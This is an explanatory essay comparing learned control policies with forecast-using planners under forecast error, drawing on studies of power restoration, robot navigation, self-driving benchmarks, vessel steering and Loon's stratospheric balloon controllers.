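Forecast errors did grow further into the future in a simulation from *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin, 2026). A storm has cut a small electricity network off from the main grid, and a controller has six hours to restore power to 15 critical loads, such as hospitals. The controller can use a battery, solar panels, a wind turbine and a generator with limited fuel. It earns reward for supplying power, especially to high-priority loads, and loses reward for disconnecting a load after restoring it.

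The researchers trained policies that received forecasts of renewable power for the next one, two, four or six hours. They used an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a policy's parameters and then moves them towards the changes that earned the most reward. They trained a separate policy at each level of forecast error, so each one could learn how far to rely on its forecasts. They also tested an MPC planner, which they describe as assuming that forecasts are accurate. The table shows total rewards:

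| Forecast error | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 6-hour policy | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.18 | 18.95 | 18.53 | 18.94 | 19.98 |
| 5% | 18.65 | 18.59 | 18.54 | 18.56 | 18.63 |
| 10% | 16.63 | 18.29 | 18.19 | 15.81 | 17.28 |
| 15% | 18.63 | 17.58 | 16.65 | 15.79 | 15.10 |
| 20% | 18.48 | 17.96 | 16.68 | 15.19 | 14.57 |
| 25% | 16.70 | 16.64 | 16.27 | 14.07 | 12.86 |

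ul Abdeen and colleagues conclude that longer forecasts generally help when errors are low or moderate and that this advantage shrinks at errors of 20% or more. Their figures suggest that it disappears sooner. The 6-hour policy has the lowest reward of the four learned policies from 10% onwards, and the 2-hour policy does at least slightly better than the 4-hour and 6-hour ones at every error level. The only clear benefit of looking further ahead is at 0%, where the 2-hour policy beats the 1-hour policy by 0.77.

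Small differences in the table may not mean much. The 1-hour policy's reward drops to 16.63 at 10% error and returns to 18.63 at 15%, which is hard to explain by forecast error and probably reflects variation between training runs. The 6-hour policy's decline is larger and more consistent. Part of it could be a training problem, because this policy learns from 72 forecast values for each renewable source, compared with 12 for the 1-hour policy. But the 6-hour policy did well with exact forecasts, so the number of inputs can't be the whole explanation.

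MPC had the highest reward with perfect forecasts, but at 15% error and above it did worse than all four of these learned policies. It fell behind the 2-hour policy just above 5% error and the 6-hour policy between 10% and 15%. All of the learned policies received forecasts, so the experiment compares how controllers use a forecast and doesn't show how a policy without one would have done.

Training a policy with imperfect forecasts doesn't guarantee good results either. The study also included 2-hour policies trained with PPO and DDPG, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO had a negative reward at every error level, including 0%. DDPG's reward fell from 10.25 with perfect forecasts to 6.29 at 25% error and was always well below MPC's. For these policies, the choice of training algorithm mattered more than the forecast error.

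In one scenario, ul Abdeen and colleagues looked at why MPC did worse than a version of their learned controller trained on many restoration tasks. MPC restored many loads early, while there was plenty of wind. When the wind dropped, it was short of stored energy and fuel and had to disconnect several of them. The learned controller began with four high-priority loads and used spare wind power to charge the battery. Over 15 scenarios, it restored 96% of the load, compared with 82% for MPC, and the average outage lasted 135 minutes instead of 185.

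MPC replanned throughout, but it couldn't recover energy it had already used. Forecast error may not explain the whole difference, because MPC also planned with a linear approximation of the network, while the learned controller trained on a more detailed simulation.

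## Why policies that ignore forecasts hold up, and what they give up

Every learned policy in the power-restoration test received a forecast. Many policies don't, and engineers often call these policies robust. They may mean that a bad forecast can't affect the policy, which is true by definition because it has no forecast input. They may mean that the policy learned to hedge by training under many random futures, which an experiment can test. Or they may mean that it will keep working when its surroundings change. Even a policy that hedges well under its training conditions may fail to do that.

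### A flat curve can be a low one

In the wind-farm test, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* plots savings against forecast noise and shows the two controllers that don't use forecasts as horizontal lines. The lines would be horizontal however well the controllers performed.

A controller can be unaffected by forecast errors and still perform badly. For comparison with his trained policies, Parfenyev tested a simple rule that always steers a vessel towards its target and ignores the current, so errors in forecasting the current cannot affect it. In a frozen snapshot of turbulence, the rule failed on both routes he tried because the vessel stalled where the current cancelled out its own motion. In turbulence that changed over time, it reached the target in about 96% of attempts on one route, but took more than twice as long as the best known path. It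 almost always failed on the other route.

A policy that ignores forecasts gives up the benefit of good ones. In the tracking example, the observation-only policy's cost was four times that of a planner with a fairly accurate forecast.

### The forecast inside a trained policy

A policy with no forecast input still has to act on some expectation about the future. It acquires one in training, because the algorithm favours the actions with the highest average reward. With enough training and a flexible enough policy, the action chosen after an observation $o$ approaches

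$$\pi(o) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(a,w) \mid o\,\right]$$

Here $r(a,w)$ is the reward from action $a$ when the exogenous process takes the value $w$, and the average is over the futures that followed $o$ in training. (For a sequence of decisions, $r$ would also include later rewards.) The policy has an *implicit forecast* because its actions depend on what usually came next in training, even though it outputs no prediction.

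An implicit forecast can include a sensible allowance for uncertainty. For the ship with a penalty of 1 for each unit of margin and 100 for entering a storm, the best margin was about 2.7. A planner needs to know the standard deviation of the forecast error to calculate this margin, but a policy could learn it by trial and error. The policy would need a lot of practice, because at that margin a ship enters the storm only about once in 300 passes.

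*Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) shows that training for reward alone can produce predictions. The policy had to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart, but received real observations only occasionally. In between, a second network generated substitutes. Training adjusted both networks to improve performance on the task, and never rewarded the second one for matching the real observations. That network still learned to fill the gaps well enough for the policy to succeed, which didn't require realistic predictions.

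In some cases, a policy must contain a model of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. By giving the agent choices between pairs of goals and recording what it does, one can estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

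$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $n$ is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most about 0.07. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore meet this standard without learning anything about a rare hazard.

The theorem assumes that the agent observes everything and that the environment's probabilities never change. It doesn't cover a policy with a single goal, such as crossing a field of sprinklers. Richens and colleagues also show that the theorem doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate results, because even perfect choices by these agents give no useful estimate of the probabilities. A specialised policy may therefore contain only a rough forecast of the few things that affect its reward.

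### When the usual future changes

An implicit forecast becomes wrong when the world no longer behaves as it did in training. In the tracking example, the observation-only policy goes to 0.8 times the target's last position, because the correlation between successive positions is 0.8. Suppose the correlation changes to $c$, while the target's average position and variance stay the same. If the policy doesn't change, its average cost becomes

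$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w_t - 0.8\,w_{t-1})^2\right] = 1.64 - 1.6c$$

The table compares this with a policy trained for the new correlation and with a planner that follows a noisy reading with an error of 0.6:

| New correlation | Cost of the old policy | Cost of a retrained policy | Cost of following the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
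| 0 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Here the planner, not the policy, has the flat curve. Below a correlation of 0.4, the old policy does worse than a controller that never moves from the target's average position. The planner does well because its reading comes from a sensor whose errors haven't changed. A statistical forecast fitted to the old data could fail in the same way as the policy.

A learned safety margin can also become wrong when conditions change. If the standard deviation of the storm's edge doubles, a ship that keeps its old margin of 2.7 enters the storm 9% of the time. Its expected cost is 11.4, compared with 5.6 for the best margin under the new conditions. If the standard deviation halves, the ship is very safe but wastes more than one unit of margin on every trip.

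Robots that move through crowds face a similar problem, because they must assume either that people will step aside or that they won't. *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained with different kinds of simulated pedestrians. All the policies receive predictions of pedestrians' paths, but they also learn from training how people respond to the robot. A policy trained among people who made way for it reached its goal in 99.2% of runs in similar crowds. In four other kinds of crowd, where some or all of the people didn't make way, its success rate was about 77%, based on the reported averages.

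Caution avoided most of these failures but made the robot's routes longer. The cautious policy was trained only among people who ignored the robot, while another was trained on all five kinds of crowd. Both succeeded in more than 90% of runs in every crowd. Santjoko and colleagues also built a controller that estimates from each person's recent movements whether they are responding to the robot, and adjusts its caution accordingly. It succeeded in 96% of runs, and its paths were on average 16.7% shorter than the cautious policy's and 7.3% shorter than those of the policy trained on every kind of crowd. Training on varied crowds was therefore a workable compromise, but adjusting to how people were responding worked better.

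Learned policies can cope with some changes. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) trained a policy among pedestrians who followed paths recorded on video and so never reacted to the robot. The policy remained reliable when the test pedestrians did react. This change may be easier than the reverse, since people who react to a robot usually try to avoid it. More varied training also helped. Pedestrian collisions fell from 13.5% to 4.4% as the video collection grew.

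Other changes do more harm. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) tested robots that follow one person through a crowd, and every method succeeded less often when the pedestrians behaved differently from those in training. Its own policy was most likely to fail in dense, fast-moving crowds and when people turned suddenly or moved in tight groups. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, report that crowd size alone can make learned policies fail if the crowd is larger than any in training, partly because of how the policies scale their inputs. They trained a policy with 11 to 16 pedestrians in a small arena, using inputs that stay in a similar range as the crowd grows. With up to 21 pedestrians, it avoided all collisions in 86% of runs, more than 60 percentage points better than other learned methods.

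Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, argue that policies given predicted paths can overfit twice, because the predictor and the policy may each work well only in crowds like those they were trained on. A policy without predictions avoids the predictor's errors, but it can still overfit to its training crowds.

### The moving-hazard benchmark

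Iceland and colleagues directly compared search with an observation-only policy in a sprinkler experiment. A robot has to cross a field 100 units long and 50 wide, moving one unit per step and turning by up to 45 degrees at a time. Each rotating sprinkler wets a sector with a radius of 10 to 20 units, and the run fails if the robot gets wet.

The experiment has four settings. The sprinklers either turn at a constant 10 degrees per second or change speed at random between 5 and 15. The robot either sees the whole field or only what is within 20 units. Iceland and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios for each setting and gave the search methods and the policy the same ones:

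| Sprinkler speeds | View | Method | Success | Average path length | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Full | A\* | 100% | 114 | 39 s before starting |
| Constant | Full | Greedy search | 100% | 137 | 11 s before starting |
| Constant | Full | Trained policy | 85.3% | 135 | 0.003 s per step |
| Constant | Limited | A\* | 96.4% | 117 | 5.7 s for the slowest replan |
| Constant | Limited | Greedy search | 92.2% | 137 | 2.2 s for the slowest replan |
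| Constant | Limited | Trained policy | 81.3% | 136 | 0.003 s per step |
| Random | Full | UCT | 75.6% | 199 | 1 s per decision |
| Random | Full | Trained policy | 76.3% | 152 | 0.003 s per step |
| Random | Limited | UCT | 74.8% | 200 | 1 s per decision |
| Random | Limited | Trained policy | 75.9% | 150 | 0.003 s per step |

With random speeds, the policy succeeded about as often as UCT, the tree search that samples possible futures. Its paths were almost a quarter shorter, and it needed less than 1% of UCT's computing time per decision on the same type of processor. This strongly favours the policy for a robot that must react within a few milliseconds. The comparison leaves out training, which took about 100 hours for each random-speed policy at the average speed reported.

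Iceland and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the hazards' movements, more than limited visibility, determines which kind of method works better. The policy's results partly support this, since its success rate fell by 9 percentage points when the speeds became random but by only 4 when its view became limited. However, with a shorter viewing distance or smaller changes in speed, limited visibility could have had the larger effect.

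It is less clear why the planner lost its lead, because the fall from 100% to 75.6% reflects both a harder task and the switch from A\* to UCT. UCT's success also depended heavily on how often it chose a new steering action. It chose one every five steps, and when it chose one at every step, its success rate was only 15.6%. More computing time raised success from 14.0% at 0.01 seconds per decision to 52.1% at 0.1 seconds and 75.6% at 1 second. UCT might have overtaken the policy with a few more seconds per decision.

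Iceland and colleagues could also have run A\* on the prediction that each sprinkler would keep its present speed. If one step lasts one second and we ignore the limits on speed, the typical error in a sprinkler's angle would be about 4 degrees after five steps, 10 degrees after ten and 27 degrees after twenty. An error of 4 degrees would put the predicted tip of the largest sprinkler off by only about 1.3 units. An A\* planner that kept a small margin and replanned every few steps might have done well, if it could replan quickly enough.

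The policy's training gave it an advantage. Iceland and colleagues first trained it for 120 million steps with constant speeds and a full view, then for another 80 million steps for each of the other settings. They never tested the constant-speed policy on random speeds without this extra training. Even after the extra training, the policy did worse with random speeds than with constant ones.

The policy also had information that helps with prediction. In the random setting, the range of sprinkler brightness in the policy's images matched the range of speeds, so a single image apparently showed how fast each sprinkler was turning. The training reward penalized the robot whenever it came within one unit of a wet area. The policy may have learned both a short-range forecast and a safety margin.

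Iceland and colleagues acknowledge that all the test scenarios came from the same family as the training scenarios. The benchmark therefore shows that a trained policy can handle random hazards of a kind it has practised on. It doesn't test sprinklers that change speed more abruptly, spray further or stop and reverse.

### Shift & Drift

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five driving programs both with noise in the car's controls and in unfamiliar cities. They call all five "planners", as is usual in research on self-driving cars, but four are learned policies or include one. CaRL learned by reinforcement learning. PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner learned to imitate human drivers. PLUTO also uses hand-written rules to refine its driving, and PDM-Closed uses only rules.

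The noise is *execution noise*, which changes the acceleration and steering that the car carries out. For example, a driver turns the wheel by 10 degrees and the car responds as if it were 12. A forecast error is a wrong prediction, such as expecting a cyclist to go straight when the cyclist turns. An unexpected crosswind could count as either, but the benchmark adds no errors to any program's predictions of other road users.

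The strongest noise in the experiment drifts slowly, so an error in one direction tends to last for several steps. The table shows scores out of 100 that combine safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. In these tests, other road users followed their recorded paths:

| Program | Familiar cities | Familiar cities with strong drifting noise | New locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 87.1 | 72.6 |
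| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 42.7 | 34.0 |

CaRL did best in both tests, but the table doesn't show that learned policies are more robust in general. The three programs that imitate human drivers lost more points than the rule-based one, both with noise and in the new locations. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that CaRL's advantage comes from the random actions it tried in training, which repeatedly put the car in bad positions and gave the policy practice in recovering. They also note that its training reward was similar to the benchmark's score and that it trained with two kinds of simulated traffic. They can't separate these explanations because they tested only one reinforcement-learning program.

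CaRL's score fell by 7 points with noise, which its training had partly prepared it for, and by 21 points in the new locations. These are four German cities and San Francisco, which have unfamiliar road layouts and many more pedestrians and cyclists. Some of the larger drop may be due to harder driving conditions, since the recorded human drivers also scored lower there, 91 compared with 96 in the familiar cities. But a policy that recovers well from noise can still have trouble in a new environment.

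The combined score also doesn't show a difference in safety. In the new locations, CaRL and PDM-Closed both avoided causing a collision in 89% of scenarios. CaRL scored higher mainly because it made more progress, covering 83% as much of the route as the human driver, compared with 50% for PDM-Closed. When the simulated vehicles could react, PDM-Closed was safer, avoiding causing a collision in 90% of scenarios, compared with 84% for CaRL. Someone who cared mostly about collisions might therefore prefer PDM-Closed, the rule-based program.

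### A forecast used only in training

A policy can also depend on a forecast that it never receives while operating. *Learning minimum-time navigation policies in two-dimensional flows with a genetic algorithm* (Parfenyev, 2026) trains small neural networks to steer a vessel through turbulence. In each of 200 generations, the algorithm tests a population of networks, keeps the best and randomly changes copies of them. For a flow that changes over time, each network receives only the vessel's position and the time, so everything it has learned about the current is in its parameters.

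The policies in his earlier study took 35–75% longer than the computed routes in changing turbulence. On the same two routes, the new policies' average times were within 4% of the computed ones. On one route, the new policy was slightly faster because it only had to reach a small region around the target. The earlier policies received the vessel's position but not the time, so they couldn't learn that the best direction at a given place changes. Much of the earlier gap therefore came from the particular policies and how they were trained, rather than from using a learned policy.

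Parfenyev then made the forecast worse by removing the smaller swirls from the flow. He trained policies on this smoothed version and tested them in the full flow. The error is realistic because forecasts of wind and ocean currents also leave out small-scale movement. Removing more swirls made the missing currents faster. He also repeated the test with vessels of different speeds.

The missing currents had little effect when they were much slower than the vessel. When they were about as fast as the vessel, it strayed far from its intended route, reached the target less often and took longer when it did. With one level of smoothing, the missing currents had a typical speed of 2.0. The fastest vessel, with a speed of 5.7, could easily correct for them, but the slowest, at 1.9, could not. Policies for slower vessels were therefore more sensitive to forecast quality.

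These policies have no forecast input, but their performance still falls as the forecast gets worse. A policy's degradation curve is guaranteed to be flat only if the forecast is used in neither its input nor its training. The policies used the vessel's actual position to correct its course, so they could respond after a current missing from the forecast had pushed it away. They could not correct for the push in advance, and they had little training in parts of the flow that their usual routes avoided.

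Parfenyev's earlier study found a similar decline with two other training methods, although the results varied a lot. With the most heavily smoothed version of a frozen flow, one method never reached the target on the first route, while the other reached it about half the time. On the second route, the results were reversed.

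## The balloon experiments: a planner and a learned controller in uncertain winds

Unlike Parfenyev's vessels, a stratospheric balloon has no propulsion to correct its course, so it recovers from a mistake about the wind only when another wind carries it back. In much of the work on balloon control, researchers took this as a reason to prefer learned policies to planners. Balloon control is also one of the few problems where researchers have given a planner and a learned policy the same wind estimates and then made the real winds deviate further from the forecast.

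### Steering by changing altitude

The balloons in these experiments fly about twice as high as passenger planes. Their task, called *station-keeping*, is to stay within 50 km of a ground station. A balloon pumps air into its outer envelope to become heavier and sink, and releases air to rise. Rising takes almost no energy, while sinking requires the pump, according to the documentation of Google's Balloon Learning Environment, an open-source simulator. Solar panels power the pump by day. At night the balloon depends on a battery, which its communication equipment also drains, so a controller that descends too often in the evening may be unable to descend again before dawn.

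The controller has a wind forecast for every altitude but knows the true wind only at the balloon's current altitude (Greaves and Castro, 2022, *The Balloon Learning Environment*). To check the forecast for another altitude, the balloon has to go there, which may use energy and carry it in the wrong direction. When no available wind blows towards the station, a good controller can zigzag between altitudes, much as a sailing boat tacks against the wind.

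### The learned controller

Loon, which closed in 2021, used balloons like these to provide internet access. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) argued that forecast errors, sparse wind measurements and the need for real-time decisions ruled out conventional control techniques.

Candido (2020) gives a more detailed reason in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Candido, who was Loon's chief technology officer, puts the number of possible decision sequences at roughly $3^{960}$, or about $10^{458}$. This matches a choice between rising, sinking and staying every three minutes for two days. He writes that even a search that skips most of these sequences produces suboptimal plans, and that uncertainty about the wind makes the problem even harder.

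This claim is weaker than saying that planning is impossible. A suboptimal plan can still be better than a learned policy's actions, and a planner that replans every hour or so does not need a perfect two-day plan.

Loon and Google trained their policy on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight in Loon's own simulator. They used distributional Q-learning, which estimates the whole range of results that might follow each action, while ordinary Q-learning estimates only the average. Osprey's commentary on the work, *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, explains that wind records are too sparse to show everything a balloon might meet. The researchers therefore added random noise to the recorded winds so the policy could practice in many winds that could plausibly have occurred. The training data also included the statistical uncertainty of the wind estimates.

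*Systems and methods for simulating wind noise models* (Rhodes and Candido, 2020), a Loon patent, describes one way to generate such noise. The method assigns an error to every combination of latitude, longitude, altitude and time, and gives nearby points similar errors. Similar errors make the task harder because they can push the balloon the wrong way for hours, whereas independent errors would largely cancel out as it drifted. But they also let the controller use a measurement at one point to help correct the forecast for the points around it.

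In July 2019, Loon flew an early version of the policy over Peru, near a second balloon controlled by StationSeeker, which Loon's engineers had designed by hand and refined over many years. The learned policy kept its balloon closer to the target throughout the test. Because each controller flew only one balloon, the test mainly showed that a policy trained in simulation could work in the real stratosphere.

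A longer trial over the Pacific used a later version, Perciatelli44. The trial lasted 39 days and covered nearly 3,000 flight hours, or about three balloons in the air at a time. Candido reports that Perciatelli44 kept balloons in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. StationSeeker flew directly towards the target, often overshot it and had to turn back. Perciatelli44 approached the target less often and prioritised staying inside the circle, which saved energy for the larger manoeuvres it needed after drifting out.

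The Pacific trial is strong evidence that a learned policy can cope with real forecast errors, since the sprinkler, power-restoration and driving tests all took place in simulators. However, StationSeeker follows rules written by experts and doesn't search through future paths, so beating it is only weak evidence of how learned policies compare with planners. Perciatelli44 also uses forecast winds, so the trial didn't test a policy without a forecast.

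Conditions during the trial may also have been favourable. Station-keeping requires winds that blow in different directions at different altitudes, and Osprey writes that reliable winds of this kind persist only for months at a time, near the equator. Disturbances from higher latitudes probably made the winds more varied during the trial. Osprey suggests that the system might do less well elsewhere.

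### How First-Order MPC plans a flight

Pasetsky and colleagues objected that researchers had dismissed planners for this task without a proper comparison, since earlier work had mainly shown that learned policies beat simple hand-written rules. Their own planner, First-Order MPC, takes its name from the first derivatives it uses to improve a plan. It works in four steps:

1. **Estimate the wind.** The planner takes the forecast for the column of air at the balloon's position and corrects it with the balloon's recent measurements. The correction comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity from scattered measurements and gives the nearest ones the most weight. Here the unknown quantity is the forecast's error. The planner then assumes that the corrected column applies at every location and will stay the same for the next 12 hours.
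2. **Choose a starting plan.** It generates 100 random plans, each of which heads for a random altitude and then roughly stays there. It adds the previous plan and one that stays near the present altitude, simulates all of them and keeps the best.
3. **Improve the plan.** It adjusts all 240 actions in the plan together, up to about 100 times, each time in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest.
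4. **Replan after 72 minutes.** It repeats these steps from the balloon's new position.

The predicted cost at each moment is

$$c = x^2 + y^2 + 50^2\,p$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the balloon's distances east and north of the station in kilometres. The term $p$ is close to 0 when the battery is well above 10% of its capacity and close to 1 when it is well below. A nearly empty battery therefore carries the same penalty as being 50 km from the station.

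The planner doesn't optimise the share of time in range directly, because this score gives the search nothing to follow. Moving a balloon from 80 km away to 70 km, for example, leaves the score unchanged but lowers the squared distance. Because Pasetsky and colleagues wrote the whole simulation as differentiable functions, software can calculate how a small change in each action would affect the total cost. If $\tilde u$ is the list of actions and $g$ is this set of derivatives, each improvement is

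$$\tilde u \;\leftarrow\; \tilde u - \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

A further function converts each number in $\tilde u$ to a pumping or venting rate within the balloon's limits. The planner simulates only about 200 plans each time, so Candido's enormous number of sequences is no obstacle. This kind of search finds the best plan near its starting point, but may miss a better one elsewhere. The random starting plans reduce this risk.

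### Results in normal winds

Pasetsky and colleagues ran both controllers on the same 10,000 simulated flights in the Balloon Learning Environment. Each flight lasted two days and took place within 10 degrees of the equator. The table shows the averages:

| | First-Order MPC | Perciatelli44 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Score on the reward designed for Perciatelli44 | 513 | 426 |
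| Power safety violations per flight | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Computing time per step | 0.131 s | 0.0011 s |

The planner's lead is about 1.8 extra hours in range per day. The margin of error on each percentage is less than 0.7 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. A power safety violation occurs when the battery is so low that the simulator stops the balloon from using its pump to descend.

The planner needed about 120 times as much computation per step as the learned policy. But each plan takes only about three seconds to compute, and the balloon then follows it for 72 minutes, so planning is fast enough to control a single balloon in real time. The policy's speed could still matter to a company with a large fleet, which was one of the advantages Candido saw in it.

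Both controllers received the same corrected wind column, so the planner's advantage didn't come from a better forecast. The planner also scored higher on Perciatelli44's own reward, so the policy's lower result isn't due to a different goal. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that the policy's neural network may be unable to represent good long-term strategies, or that its training stopped too early. They couldn't tell which, and propose training the same network to imitate the planner to find out.

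The simulator may also have favoured the planner, which predicted the balloon's motion with nearly the same equations that the Balloon Learning Environment uses to simulate it. Perciatelli44 was trained in Loon's simulator, whose winds and physics may have been somewhat different. The close match in equations can't fully explain the planner's advantage, though, because the planner still beat Perciatelli44 when it used a much simpler model of the balloon.

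More training might close much of the gap. Greaves and Castro also show results for a fine-tuned version of Perciatelli44. Pasetsky and colleagues estimate that this version stays in range about 38% of the time, while a different published score implies about 34%. The planner's lead over it would be 1 to 5 percentage points. Nobody has released the fine-tuned policy, so Pasetsky and colleagues couldn't test it on the same flights.

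Pasetsky and colleagues also tested another planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which samples many random variations of a plan and combines them, giving more weight to the better ones. With the same cost function, MPPI kept the balloon in range 30.1% of the time over 1,000 flights, compared with 37.1% for First-Order MPC and 29.6% for the learned policy, Perciatelli44. In 92 of those flights, MPPI let the pressure in the balloon rise too high, which ended the flight early, and the remaining time counted as out of range. The researchers think further engineering could improve MPPI, but in these tests the choice between the two planners made about as much difference as the choice between First-Order MPC and the learned policy.

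### Which parts of the planner mattered

To find out what the planner's advantage depended on, Pasetsky and colleagues changed one setting at a time and ran 1,000 flights for each value:

| Setting | Values tested | Effect on time in range | Values that did not beat Perciatelli44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours | Rose up to 12 hours, then fell | 1.5 hours |
| Time between plans | 0.6, 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 hours | Higher with more frequent replanning | 9.6 hours |
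| Random starting plans | 1, 5, 25, 100 and 250 | Rose, but by less each time | None |
| Detail of the balloon model | Five levels | Rose, but by less each time | None |
| Wind data | Four kinds | Best when corrected by measurements | None |

The planner beat the policy in normal winds without careful tuning. It still did better when it started from a single random plan, or when its balloon model ignored temperature, changes in pressure and the battery. But it had to look more than an hour and a half ahead and replan at least every few hours.

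The drop at 24 hours is consistent with distant forecasts doing more harm than good, as in the earlier examples with growing errors. But a longer horizon also makes this planner's assumption of a constant wind less realistic and its search harder. A 24-hour plan has 480 actions to adjust, and each improvement changes the whole plan by a fixed total amount, so the average change to each action is smaller. Pasetsky and colleagues didn't report a 24-hour test with exact winds, which would show how much of the drop the forecast caused.

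The comparison of wind data is more informative about forecasts. The planner used one of four sources:

- the full forecast, which varies with place and time
- the forecast for the column of air at the balloon's position, held constant
- the same column corrected by the balloon's measurements
- an equal mixture of the corrected column and the full forecast

The corrected column did better than the full forecast, even though it contains no information about future winds or winds elsewhere. The mixture did best, but only marginally. In these simulations, correcting the forecast's present errors was more useful than knowing its predictions for later. All four versions beat Perciatelli44, including the two without any correction, so the planner could outperform the policy even with worse wind data.

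### Three times the normal noise

These results all come from the simulator's normal level of forecast error. The simulator first generates a forecast $W_0$, then adds a random pattern of errors $b$ to produce the wind that actually moves the balloon. For their noise test, Pasetsky and colleagues multiplied the errors by a factor $\mu$:

$$W = W_0 + \mu\, b$$

They ran 100 flights at each value of $\mu$ and calculated how much longer the planner kept the balloon in range than the policy did. The planner's advantage shrank as $\mu$ increased and disappeared at about $\mu = 3$. At higher noise levels, the policy did better.

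100 flights are too few to locate the crossover point precisely. Based on the margins of error from the 10,000 flights, each controller's average over 100 flights is uncertain by about 6 percentage points. If the two controllers' results were unrelated, the difference between them would be uncertain by almost 9 points, which is more than the planner's advantage in normal winds. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both controllers flew in the same winds.

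Because larger deviations also change the task, Pasetsky and colleagues reported only the difference between the two controllers. That difference may have shrunk because the planner got worse while the policy stayed the same, or because both got worse but the planner did so faster. They describe the policy as relatively robust, but their figures don't show which happened.

They say the planner's performance declines because it treats the wind estimate as certain at every noise level. If measurements correct the same share of the error at each noise level, tripling the noise also triples the remaining error. The planner would then choose more and more paths that work only in the estimated wind.

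For the policy, Pasetsky and colleagues point to how the software prepares wind speeds for the neural network. The software compresses them so that they can't exceed a maximum value. The network therefore receives much the same input for an extreme wind as for a strong but familiar one, and the policy may fall back on general station-keeping behavior it learned in training. The researchers say it is unclear whether that training included winds as strong as those in the test.

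These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them. One test would be to limit the planner's wind speeds in the same way. If its results at high noise improved, the policy's advantage would have come partly from a simple input filter, which any planner could use. They also suggest that future planners could use the Gaussian process's estimate of its uncertainty. If such a planner kept its lead at $\mu = 3$, this would be good evidence that the original planner lost its lead because it treated the forecast as certain.

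There are at least two other possibilities. Perciatelli44 trained in winds with added noise, so it may have learned to avoid manoeuvres that work only when the forecast is right. It may also have had information that the planner didn't use. Greaves and Castro write that the simulator gives a controller a measure of uncertainty along with its wind estimates, and Osprey mentions the same kind of information in the policy's training. Pasetsky and colleagues, however, list only the wind column and the balloon's state as the policy's inputs. If the policy did receive the uncertainty, it had more information than the planner used about how far to trust the wind estimates they shared, which would matter most when the noise was high.

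### Errors in real stratospheric winds

How often a real balloon would meet errors beyond the crossover depends on how wrong real wind estimates are. *Strateole 2 balloons reveal persistent errors in reanalyzed winds and trajectory calculations* (Cadiou, Plougonven and colleagues, 2026) compares the winds that carried 25 balloons through the tropical stratosphere between 2019 and 2022 with the winds in ERA5. ERA5 is a widely used *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecasting model. The comparison suits this problem well because the Balloon Learning Environment's forecasts come from a program trained on ERA5.

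The errors had a standard deviation of 3.76 metres per second in the east–west direction and 3.24 in the north–south direction. ERA5 also underestimated winds from the west by about 2 metres per second on average. These errors are large compared with the winds, since the balloons typically travelled about 660 km in a day, an average speed of less than 8 metres per second.

Cadiou and colleagues also used ERA5 winds to calculate where each balloon should have drifted. After 24 hours, half of the calculated positions were wrong by more than 260 km, over five times the radius of the station-keeping circle, and a tenth by more than 600 km. Paths calculated from real forecasts were only slightly worse, with errors about 10% more spread out. Most of the error was therefore already in the estimate of the current wind, before any forecasting.

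These errors help explain the balloon planner's settings. Combining the two directions gives a typical error of about 5 metres per second, excluding the average bias. An error of that size would move a balloon just over 20 km from its planned position if it lasted 72 minutes, and more than 200 km if it lasted for a full 12-hour plan. A planner can recover from the smaller displacement within the circle, but a balloon that followed the whole plan would often end up far outside it.

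Real errors also last long enough for measurements to be useful, at least for the east–west wind. Cadiou and colleagues found that inaccurate paths were usually inaccurate from the start. The error in the east–west wind at the beginning of a path gave a reasonable estimate of how far off the calculated longitude would be a day later. The relationship was much weaker for the north–south wind, whose errors changed more during the day. A correction based on recent measurements should therefore help a real planner more with east–west drift. But these balloons couldn't control their altitude, so the results don't show how well a measurement at one altitude predicts the error at another.

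The structure of the real errors resembles that of the simulated ones. Cadiou and colleagues report that the north–south error was about 0.48 times the actual wind, because ERA5 underestimates the strength of atmospheric waves. The reanalysis therefore gave, on average, about 0.52 times the actual wind. The correlation between the two was 0.72. Dividing the square of this correlation by 0.52 gives the average actual wind for each unit of wind in the reanalysis:

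$$\frac{0.72^2}{0.52} \approx 1.0$$

The east–west figures also give a result close to 1 once the average bias is removed. In this respect, ERA5 behaves like a forecast that the true winds vary around, rather than a noisy measurement of them. The simulator generates its winds in the same way.

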